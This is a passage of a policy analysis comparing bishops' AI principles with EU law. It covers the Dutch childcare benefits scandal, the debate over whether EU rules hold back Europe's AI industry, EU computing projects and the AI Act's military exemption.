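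That right is stronger than it looks. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency claims trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh its interest against hers.

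Thomas Ploug, a Danish professor of AI ethics, argued at the EU's seminar with the churches that regulation should include rights like these. CEC reported that he thinks people who can enforce such rights can defend themselves and influence how and where others use AI. The AI Act instead mostly imposes duties on companies and gives authorities the power to enforce them. People who suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, but the Act gives them no claim to compensation.

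Compensation has to come from other laws. The GDPR allows claims for financial and emotional harm from unlawful use of personal data. The revised law on defective products covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technical evidence is too difficult for the claimant. That law does not help a rejected job applicant, who may still have to prove fault under national law, and her chances vary by country. Existing law partly covers the third principle and will cover it much better once the high-risk duties apply.

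### Discrimination, exclusion and manipulation

EU equality law already forbids employers to reject people because of their sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, whatever tools they use. The AI Act will add duties meant to prevent discrimination. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and correct any they find. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They will have to identify the groups it could harm and plan what to do if it does, including how people can complain.

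Outside employment, EU law covers fewer kinds of discrimination. It bans racial discrimination in housing, welfare and the sale of goods, but governments have never agreed on a directive proposed in 2008 that would extend this protection to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The racial equality directive also does not cover different treatment based on nationality.

The ban on manipulative AI, which has applied since February 2025, covers techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability or poverty. A gambling app that learned when each user was least able to stop might well fall under one of these bans if the losses were serious. Ordinary personalised advertising remains legal. The Digital Services Act also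 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users and from showing minors advertising based on profiling. These rules come closer to a test for manipulation than the principle does, although the "significant harm" requirement excludes small, frequent nudges.

Exclusion gets the least attention in EU law, which has no general right to deal with a human being. Since June 2026, customers who buy financial services at a distance, including insurance, can ask for a person before signing if the company uses a chatbot or a similar tool, and in justified cases afterwards. An elderly man with private health cover could rely on this rule if his insurer closed its telephone line, but not against a public health fund or his landlord. EU law therefore covers the fourth principle only in part, addressing discrimination at work well but exclusion poorly.

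### The uniqueness of the person

The fifth principle probably draws on no. 94 of *Antiqua et nova*, which quotes Pope Francis's refusal to let "the uniqueness of the person" be identified with "a set of data" and applies it to social scoring. Francis added that someone's past behaviour should not deny them the chance to change. If the bishops had this passage in mind, the principle is at least partly a warning about lasting records and scores of people's behaviour.

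EU law partly addresses that warning. The AI Act's ban on social scoring covers scores that lead to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the original behaviour. The Act also forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The GDPR lets people have wrong data about them corrected and, in many cases, old data deleted.

EU law is less consistent about what can be treated as a commodity. Article 3 of the Charter prohibits making the human body or its parts a source of financial gain. This is close to the bishops' language, but it concerns organs rather than data profiles. The preamble to a 2019 directive on digital content states that personal data cannot be considered a commodity, yet the directive gives consumer rights to people who provide their data in exchange for an online service. This is sensible, since those people deserve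 protection too, but it means the directive regulates a trade that treats personal data as a commodity.

The EU regulates the terms of this trade. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either accept personalised advertising or pay, without offering a free and less intrusive alternative. Someone who sells a complete record of his private life can later withdraw his consent, and the consent is void if he never gave it freely. But nobody may stop him from selling. A bishop might think the law should stop him, but that would override the seller's agency, which the first principle treats as paramount.

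Workers who label data for AI companies have less protection than users. The EU's directive on human rights in supply chains could oblige buyers of AI to ask how their suppliers treat these workers. The earlier simplification package narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, which have until July 2029 to comply.

The demand that AI not "displace" human uniqueness has hardly any counterpart in existing EU law. If the bishops mean jobs, employers must consult staff before large redundancies but may still replace workers with software. If they mean friends and carers, the AI Act requires that users be told a companion chatbot is a machine, but does not limit how long they talk to it. If they are concerned about the belief that a machine can be a person, no EU law gives AI legal personality, and no law could forbid the belief without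 violating freedom of thought.

The most practical way to write this principle into law would be to reserve certain acts for human beings. The EU has done so in one field with the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to apply from 2 December 2026. Under the directive, only a human being may decide to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a food courier. The legislators seem to have thought that a person who loses her livelihood is owed a decision by another person, regardless of whether software would decide more accurately. This is very close to what the bishops are saying. The AI Act's preamble similarly states that a judge's final decision must remain "a human-driven activity".

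Legislators could extend such a list to school exclusions or the withdrawal of medical treatment, but reserving an act for humans makes it slower and more expensive. A care home that cannot find a night nurse may have to choose between a monitoring system and nobody, and a rule against machines would then leave its residents worse off. Reservation works best for decisions that someone must make anyway, and less well for care that is in short supply. Existing EU law partly covers what the fifth principle says about data, but it covers what the principle says about uniqueness only through a few reserved decisions.

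### The digital and technological commons

The sixth principle is hard to compare with any law until someone decides what these commons are. There are at least three candidates.

The first is open software, which anyone may use, study and change. The scarce resource is the time of the people who maintain it, because copying a program, unlike grazing a pasture, does not use it up. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a back door hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of an overworked volunteer who maintained the tool almost alone. Companies worldwide depended on the volunteer's work without paying for it. On this reading, responsible governance means providing money and staff for shared tools. EU law mostly offers relief from duties instead. The AI Act exempts many open systems, and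 the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has lighter rules for foundations that support open software.

Shared data, the second candidate, includes public statistics, weather records and works such as Wikipedia. AI companies can burden these resources by collecting from them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated programs gathering material for AI. Donors pay for that traffic. EU law requires public bodies to release some valuable data free of charge, and recognises organisations that collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. It also lets copyright holders reserve their works against commercial text and data mining, but this right is of little use to Wikipedia's volunteers, who publish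 under a free licence because they want others to reuse their work. No EU rule requires heavy users of shared data to contribute to its upkeep.

The third candidate is infrastructure, such as computing centres, networks and AI models. The EU pays for shared supercomputers, and in 2025 France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded a European consortium for digital commons to develop and maintain shared public tools. A later budget can reverse these spending decisions, and they create no duty for the private companies that own most of the world's AI infrastructure.

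Leo XIV's complaint in *Magnifica humanitas* that a few companies control platforms, data and computing power points towards this third meaning, as does the history of the phrase. Pope Francis called for systems of governance for the "global commons" in a passage about the oceans in *Laudato si'* (no. 174), his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Catholic social teaching also holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so private owners must use their property with the needs of others in mind. A company could keep its data centres under that teaching, but would owe the public something in return, such as fair access for universities or an account of how it sets its models' values.

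Leo calls for legal frameworks and independent oversight, so the bishops more likely want public rules for privately owned systems than government takeovers of them. If so, open software and shared data are good examples of commons but not the main concern.

On this reading, the closest EU law is the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let users move their data and to give competitors access to certain functions. It covers services such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. Because it aims at fair competition, it protects a rival company's access better than a school's. EU law partly covers the sixth principle for open software and shared data, but largely does not cover it for concentrated control of models and computing power, which is what the encyclical is about.

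### Democracy and the rule of law

The EU has legislated more fully on this principle than on any other. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections and public debate. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to carry a label identifying who paid for them, and online advertisers have needed voters' explicit consent to target them. The duty to disclose deepfakes began in August 2026. AI built to influence how people vote will also count as high-risk.

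These laws also address the risk that an authority might remove true content it dislikes. When platforms delete a post, they must give the user a reason, and the user can challenge the deletion. Mistakes will still happen, and correcting them after polling day is of little use.

Article 47 of the Charter supports the rule of law by guaranteeing an effective remedy before a court, and judges have applied it to AI. In June 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that governments may not screen air passengers with self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because passengers might be unable to find out why the system had flagged them and so could not challenge it. The ruling concerned one directive, but its reasoning would also apply to a ministry that refused permits on the advice of software whose workings no judge could review. Existing law covers the seventh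 principle, although some of the rules are new and the high-risk duties for courts and elections have not yet started.

| Principle | Closest EU rules | Who must act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dignity and agency | Human oversight (AI Act); limits on automated decisions (GDPR) | Providers and users of high-risk systems; anyone who automates serious decisions | Partly covered |
| 2. Standards for innovation | Energy and water reporting; energy records for models | Data centre operators; model providers | Care for creation partly covered; the rest not covered as a duty on innovators |
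| 3. Responsibility, transparency, accountability | Division of duties and right to an explanation (AI Act); GDPR; product liability | Providers, users, manufacturers | Partly covered |
| 4. No discrimination, exclusion or manipulation | Equality law; data quality, rights assessments and bans (AI Act); Digital Services Act | Employers, public bodies, providers, platforms | Partly covered; weakest on exclusion |
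| 5. Uniqueness; no reduction to data or commodities | Social scoring ban; GDPR; Platform Work Directive | Authorities, companies, work platforms | Data partly covered; uniqueness not covered |
| 6. Digital commons | Open data rules; exemptions for open software; Digital Markets Act | Public bodies; the largest platforms | Software and data partly covered; models and computing power largely not |
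| 7. Democracy and the rule of law | Digital Services Act; political advertising rules; Charter | The largest platforms, advertisers, governments | Covered |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Comparing texts can make the law look more protective than it is. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a harder test of the law because a wealthy EU state with independent courts and a data protection authority caused it.

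The Netherlands pays working parents an advance towards childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 its tax authority chose which claims to check using a risk classification model, a self-learning program that gave each claim a score. An official reviewed the claims with the highest scores but, according to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, was not told why they had scored high. From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

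Parents who failed a check because of a minor error, such as leaving part of their own contribution unpaid, often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €15,000 and could not account for €300 might owe all €15,000. If officials decided she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary payment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

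The government at first estimated that it had wronged about 26,000 parents, and has since recognised more than 40,000. Authorities placed 1,675 children from affected families in care between 2015 and 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands, which warned that its figures did not show that the scandal had caused the placements. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

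The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The benefit required only that applicants live in the country legally, so the tax authority could have checked just that. It had also kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million people that it should have deleted years before. In December 2021, the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

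The model was only part of the cause. In one of the best-known episodes, in 2014, officials came to suspect a childcare agency without the help of a risk score and stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used it. It is not known how many of the victims the model selected.

Five of the seven principles were clearly broken. The tax authority discriminated (the fourth). Its officials relied on scores they could not question (the first), and parents who asked for their files received pages that were largely blacked out (the third). Families were labelled as fraudsters by officials who knew nothing about them (the fifth). The parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law (the seventh). Justice and solidarity (the second) were also missing, though this was a failure of welfare policy more than of innovation.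 The principle on the commons was not relevant to the case.

Several EU duties would apply to such a model today or will in future:

| Duty | What it would have meant for the tax authority | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No use of nationality without need; deletion of old records; an assessment of the risks to people's data | 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on social scoring | Possibly no score based on nationality at all | 2 February 2025 |
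| High-risk duties, for a new system | Bias checks, logs, real human oversight, a rights assessment, notice to parents and an explanation on request | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, for a system already in use by a public authority | The provider's duties and the tax authority's own, even if the design never changed | 2 August 2030 |

The ban on social scoring may be the most useful of these, because it is already in force. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans give the example of a welfare agency that estimates the likelihood of fraud from facts with no apparent relevance, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse. The Dutch model looks similar. But a tax authority could argue that its other indicators, such as income and past errors, were relevant, and a court would have to decide how much one irrelevant indicator matters.

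There is also some doubt about whether the AI Act's high-risk duties would cover the Dutch model. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are entitled to benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Dutch model only selected claims for an official to review, so a government might argue that this step comes before evaluation. The better reading is probably that picking out suspect claims is part of evaluating them. On that reading, the tax authority could not use the exception for minor preparatory tasks, because a system that profiles individuals never qualifies.

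With these duties in place, officials would probably have discovered the nationality indicator before the model selected its first family. Parents could also have learned that a score had played a part in their case. Yet the GDPR already applied during the last months in which the model used nationality, and the authority enforcing it did not publish its findings until July 2020. When a right depends on a regulator's investigation, a family may lose its home years before it can benefit from that right.

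The AI Act would not have covered other parts of the scandal. The tax authority kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. Because this was an ordinary database, only data protection law applied, and the tax authority received a further fine of €3.7 million for it in 2022. Officials also needed no AI to suspect a whole childcare agency in 2014. Removing nationality from the model would not have entirely removed its influence, because a program can pick out many of the same people through other indicators, such as low income or neighbourhood.

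No AI rule would have changed the Dutch requirement that parents repay all their childcare benefits over a small mistake. Even with a perfectly unbiased model, Dutch and foreign families would have faced ruinous bills at the same rate. The EU has little say in how a member state designs its childcare benefits, so only Dutch legislators and judges could have changed that requirement. The bishops were therefore right to address their principles to national governments as well as to the EU.

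## Whether Europe can regulate AI and also build it

The bishops ask Europe to lead in regulating AI and also to build more of it. Many companies think that leading in regulation would keep Europe from building more. Their case draws heavily on *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy and former president of the European Central Bank.

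Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, according to Legal Dive. He praised the ambition of the GDPR and the AI Act but warned that their complexity and overlaps could hold back European industry, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. One overlap arises when a company wants to find out whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority. It needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR makes hard to use.

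The argument is about timing as much as cost. A thirty-person company that makes hospital triage software must pay for lawyers, documentation and tests before its first sale. A rival in Texas can sell at home first and use the income to pay for compliance when it expands to Europe. Legal uncertainty makes this worse, because a company can't budget reliably for a rule that two national authorities may read differently. An investor choosing between the two companies has a reason to prefer the Texan one.

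In the summer of 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the EU to pause the AI Act's high-risk duties. Draghi (2025) also asked for a pause in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech one year after his report, and called the Act a "source of uncertainty". A Commission director replied that a pause was "not on the table", according to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change*. Two months later, the Commission proposed a pause as part of the Digital Omnibus.

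### What the rules cost

Draghi says the GDPR has raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. His figure matches a finding by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues, who used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They found that the European companies cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15%, and calculated that a rise of about 20% in the price of data would have produced the same response.

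This design is much better than a survey of managers, because both groups faced the same technology and only one faced the new law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a similar effect on mobile apps. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by half. Industry is therefore right that European rules can reduce innovation. But storing less personal data was one of the law's aims, and neither study measured the value of the privacy people gained.

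There are only forecasts for the AI Act, because its high-risk duties have not started. In 2021 the Commission estimated that the supplier of a high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on compliance and €3,000–7,500 on verification, a total of 5–9% of the system's value. The economists who prepared these figures estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A maker of medical devices already has such a system, but a start-up that sells hiring software probably doesn't. The expense would be serious for a company with annual sales of €1 million.

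The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, used the same figures to estimate a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The economists objected that it had treated all AI as high-risk, while the Commission expected the duties to cover 5–15% of systems. Their objection is sound, so the €31 billion estimate should carry little weight. The burden on small companies in the regulated fields is the better argument.

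Counts of laws are weaker evidence. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing EU Digital Regulation*, published by a technology industry association, counts about 45 EU digital laws at the end of 2019 and 98 in 2024, and describes this as growth of 30% a year. The compound rate is closer to 17%, and a two-page amendment counts as much as the AI Act. Lawfare reports that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies call regulation and paperwork their greatest challenge, but that figure covers all kinds of rules.

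### Products that came late or not at all

ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) gives two examples of business the EU lost. Meta decided not to release its latest AI model there, citing regulatory concerns, and the American data company Scale AI chose London for its European headquarters. Google's chatbot Bard also reached the EU late, in July 2023, about four months after Britain and the United States. Apple's AI features came to European iPhones in spring 2025, some five months after their American release.

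European users lost something from these delays, but the AI Act did not cause them. Meta made its decision in July 2024, before the Act was in force, while it was in a dispute with data protection authorities over training on users' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act. Google launched Bard in Britain but held it back in the EU, even though Britain had kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving. The Irish regulator had said that Google had not given it enough information. The authorities applied nearly the same law differently, which supports Draghi's complaint about uncertainty more than a complaint about strict rules.

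A company may also withhold a product for tactical reasons, since disappointed customers put pressure on legislators. Meta and Apple were both contesting EU decisions at the time. Outsiders cannot tell how much of a delay was due to legal caution and how much to bargaining.

### How far behind Europe is

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the most recent figures on private investment and notable models. Its model figures use a list, compiled by hand by the research group Epoch AI, of models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, measures venture capital separately. Estimates of computing capacity are rougher. Epoch AI has figures for large clusters of AI chips in May 2025. The *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project,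 assumes a European share of about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025.

| Measure | United States | China | Europe | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 2 (one French, one British) | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 639 | Stanford HAI |
| Share of AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% | EU 6%, Britain 5% | OECD |
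| Share of AI computing power | About 75% | 15% | About 5% | Epoch AI; Europe 2031 |

The model counts are approximate, since Stanford HAI's own web page gives different figures for the same year, 59 American and 35 Chinese models. The investment figures leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Any plausible correction to these numbers would still leave Europe far behind the United States.

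Europe had about a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States but received one fourteenth of the money. Its founders can evidently start companies, but they have much more trouble raising the hundreds of millions that a leading model requires. The funding gap is also widening. In 2025, private investment grew by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe.

### Other causes of the gap

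Draghi never blamed regulation alone. In his 2024 report he noted that all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion had started within the previous fifty years, while nobody in the EU had built a company worth €100 billion from scratch in that time. Nearly all of that period came before the GDPR, and all of it before the AI Act applied. Carmakers had been Europe's largest spenders on research for twenty years, and in 2021 EU companies spent €270 billion less on research and innovation than American companies.

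Energy is another cause. In his 2025 speech Draghi said that industrial electricity cost on average more than twice as much in the EU as in the United States, and that power made up as much as 40% of a data centre's operating costs. At American electricity prices, a data centre with that 40% share would cut its operating costs by about a fifth, though its chips would cost roughly the same. Fortune (2026) adds that Europe's fragmented grids make it hard to move renewable power to where companies need it.

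The market is also divided. A company expanding from Lyon to Munich faces a different company law, tax authority and language, which is why Draghi wants a single set of corporate rules that companies could choose instead of national ones. The Commission has since proposed a version, the "EU Inc." framework, which COMECE commented on.

Computing power is scarce partly because a few companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe has less capacity, and it is scattered. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* concludes that Europe's clusters are each too small to train the most advanced models unless developers link them in a single training run.

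Comparisons with Japan and South Korea help separate these causes from the effect of the rules. Japan has a light AI law without penalties, but its AI companies raised only $1.1 billion in 2025, less than those of France or Germany, so light rules are not enough. South Korean companies raised $1.8 billion and still produced five notable models, more than all of Europe. Four of the five came from LG, an electronics group that could fund the research itself. This suggests that it matters a great deal whether a country already has large technology companies.

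Britain is the best comparison for industry's case, since it has no equivalent of the AI Act. By the OECD's figures, British AI companies attracted nearly six times as much venture capital per inhabitant as those in the EU. By Stanford HAI's figures, which are less than half as high for Britain, they attracted about two and a half times as much. Lighter rules may explain some of this advantage, but London was Europe's main centre for venture capital long before the AI Act, and DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, started there in 2010, when Britain was an EU member. Britain also received only a tenth as much private AI investment per inhabitant as the United States, so no longer being subject to EU law did not close that larger gap.

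Business adoption varies even more inside the EU. According to Eurostat, about 20% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, but the share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. The same AI Act and GDPR apply in both countries, so skills, company size and digital infrastructure must explain most of the difference.

The AI Act also does not easily explain Europe's lack of leading models. It applies to anyone who sells in the EU, including OpenAI and Google, so it gives an American developer no direct advantage over a French one in the European market. The French developer may still suffer more, because it depends more on European customers and has fewer lawyers. Yet Draghi said in 2025 that the first rules had caused no major complications and that the Commission's guidance had clarified developers' responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the rules for uses such as health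 care and critical infrastructure.

The evidence suggests that EU rules, and especially the way authorities apply them, probably slow some products and burden small companies in regulated fields. But the rules are unlikely to be the main reason Europe has so few leading models.

Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission for cutting rules without rigorously analysing the effects, and for paying too little attention to who gains and who loses. If a hiring-software company saves €50,000 because it no longer has to test for bias, some applicants may lose out because the software wrongly rejects them.

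### What the EU is building

The EU's effort has two main levels. The first is "AI factories", public supercomputing centres that give researchers, start-ups and small companies access to AI chips and technical help. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) runs the programme, and the EU and national governments buy supercomputers through it. Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* reports a €1.5 billion investment in the first seven, with new machines due by the end of 2026. EuroHPC JU chose the last six in October 2025, bringing the total to nineteen (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

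Private consortia would build and run the far larger "gigafactories". Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The EU plans up to seven, with €10 billion in public funding, the Associated Press reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

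Only about €1 billion of that sum was committed at the launch, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU, and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. The EU would therefore contribute at most €5 billion, and national governments would have to provide much of the rest. The Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, most of which private investors would have to pay.

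The timetable has slipped more than once. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the bidding in "February 2026 or later" and did so on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In early November it moved the deadline for one of the two groups of bids to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. EAIF (2026), an association of European AI companies, had warned in March that many governments would struggle to commit money so quickly. The other bids were due on 3 December. Nobody has yet won a contract or started building.

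Even if the gigafactories are built on schedule, their effect would be modest. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025) estimates that the largest AI factories have the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. If seven gigafactories each had four times as much, they would add 700,000 H100 equivalents, about 4% of the world's total at the end of 2025. That total has more than tripled every year since 2022. Private projects will matter more. *Compute Forecast* projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, which would leave Europe's share only slightly above 5%.

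These centres would not end Europe's dependence on others either. The chips will be American designs, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. A European data centre at least places the machines under European law, which gives a hospital some protection if a foreign government orders its cloud company to cut it off.

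The third part of the effort is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and would give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control. Answering a question from Parliament in March, Virkkunen (2026) had given 2030 as the target for the tripling and promised simpler permits. EUDCA (2026), the data centre industry's association, welcomed the proposal. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it has no legal effect yet.

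The whole strategy calls for caution. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* notes that European providers' share of the cloud market fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, while the EU was spending billions on cloud projects. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) warns that poorly targeted support for European copies of American services could take money from fields where Europe might lead. In his speech, Draghi named industrial automation as one such field. European companies hold more than half of the world market, yet only about 10% of manufacturers used AI in the previous year. A better system for detecting faults on a production line might do more for Europe than another chatbot, and the AI Act would leave most such systems alone.

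### What a human-centred model would do differently

European ownership would not by itself produce the human-centred AI that the bishops want. A company in Paris, like one in California, can design a companion app to keep lonely people talking, and a European monopoly would raise the same problems as a foreign one.

In a speech in August 2026, Leo XIV said that good laws should encourage technological creativity and protect users from exploitation, and that oversight should prevent any "single ideology or interest" from dictating the values in AI systems (Vatican (2026)). For a developer, this could mean publishing the values a model is trained to follow and letting outsiders dispute them. To follow the eight principles, the developer would also use data that people had agreed to share or had at least not withheld, pay its data labellers properly, report the model's energy and water use,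 and make the model work well in languages that few customers speak, such as Maltese and Estonian.

In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Although Switzerland is outside the EU, the team designed the model with the AI Act in mind. The developers published their training data and methods and respected website owners' requests not to use their pages, including requests made after the text was collected. Apertus was less capable than the best commercial models, and Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes none from Switzerland. Some of the gap was due to money and computing power. Some may also be due to the limits on its training data, since a developer who leaves out disputed data has less to train on.

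The gigafactories give European governments a practical way to promote such models. Public bodies will buy computing time at the new sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), and could reserve it for hospitals, universities and open models. EAIF wants priority for European start-ups, small companies and research institutions. The tender already asks for energy and water efficiency, which matches the bishops' care for creation. But according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the tender also calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". If the operators need high-paying customers to stay in business, an advertising company may get more time on the machines than a hospital.

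### What would settle the dispute

The delay to the high-risk duties gives researchers a way to test how the AI Act affects investment and new products. Hiring software will face these duties from December 2027, while similar business software, such as programs that plan deliveries, will not. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after that date, in both the EU and Britain. If hiring software fell behind delivery software in the EU but not in Britain, the AI Act would be the likely cause. If both did equally badly in the EU, expensive energy, scarce capital or the divided market would be better explanations.

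Investment in European hiring software could provide earlier evidence. If fear of the duties was holding companies back, that investment should have picked up after the EU confirmed the delay in July 2026. But an increase would be ambiguous, because companies might also be launching early to qualify for the exemption for existing systems.

The test would not work for the most advanced models, because there are too few of them and one large investment in one French company could change the result. Better evidence would come if a European developer got as much money and computing power as its American competitors while EU rules stayed the same. If it still could not keep up, and its engineers could point to specific legal duties that had slowed them, industry would have a much stronger case.

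## Peace, weapons and international rules

The eighth principle, that AI must contribute to peace and human fraternity, is the hardest of the eight to reconcile with EU law and policy. The EU's AI Act does not apply to weapons. National governments control Europe's armies and are buying more weapons that use AI because they fear Russia, and the EU treaties give EU institutions little power to stop them.

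### How the AI Act leaves out military AI

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, not on who carries it out, so it also covers a private contractor that sifts intercepted messages for an intelligence service. Because the purpose must be exclusive, software that finds vehicles in satellite images is exempt if only armies use it. If the maker also sells it to insurers or the police, the Act applies to those sales. According to the preamble, the Act also applies to a military system when someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily.

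The legislators based this on the EU treaties. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility of each Member State". Defence belongs to the common foreign and security policy, where governments usually decide unanimously and cannot pass legislation, and where the Court of Justice can review very few matters. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to create a single market, which is a poor legal basis for regulating how armies fight. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

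The EU treaties probably did not require such a wide exemption. The European Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only military systems, and the governments in the Council pushed to add defence and national security. In the 2020 Privacy International case, the Court of Justice held that a measure obliging telecoms companies to hand over data does not fall outside EU law merely because it aims to protect national security. The legislators could perhaps have kept some duties for companies that supply intelligence services, though the argument that the treaties require an exemption is stronger for weapons.

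The main law that applies instead is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Commanders may attack only military targets, must take precautions to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Every EU member has joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that also requires governments to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon before adopting it.

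None of these rules expressly requires a human to make each decision to fire, and they deal poorly with software errors. Suppose a drone's software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. If the attack broke the law, the state owes reparation. But a court can normally convict a commander of a war crime only if she acted with intent or knowledge, so a commander who reasonably trusted the software would have committed no crime. The bishops' third principle, on responsibility and accountability, is therefore weakest in war, where mistakes do the most harm.

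### What Europe spends on military AI

No reliable figure exists for total spending on military AI, because governments usually buy it as part of a drone, a radar or a command system. But overall defence budgets are growing fast. EU governments spent €343 billion in 2024 and expected to spend €381 billion in 2025, according to the European Defence Agency. In May 2025 the Council created SAFE, a scheme of up to €150 billion in EU-backed loans for arms purchases, and listed AI as eligible.

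France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 with about €300 million a year, and its armed forces ministry has since signed an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. The AI Act covers Mistral's commercial models but not a version that only the army uses. In February 2026, German legislators approved first contracts worth around €540 million for attack drones from the German companies Helsing and Stark.

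The EU also funds military research directly. Its European Defence Fund had about €1.07 billion for joint projects in 2025 and about €1 billion in 2026, only some of it for AI. The 2025 sum was less than 0.3% of what national governments expected to spend on defence, so those governments make the important choices. The treaties forbid the EU to charge military operations to its budget, but the Fund is legally based on the EU's powers over industry and research. The EU can therefore help develop military AI that its own AI law does not regulate.

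The Fund may not, however, support lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of "meaningful human control" over the choice of human targets and the decision to strike them. This condition is probably the closest EU law comes to the eighth principle, and it shows that the treaties allow the EU to set rules for weapons it funds. The condition does not apply to weapons that governments buy with their own money.

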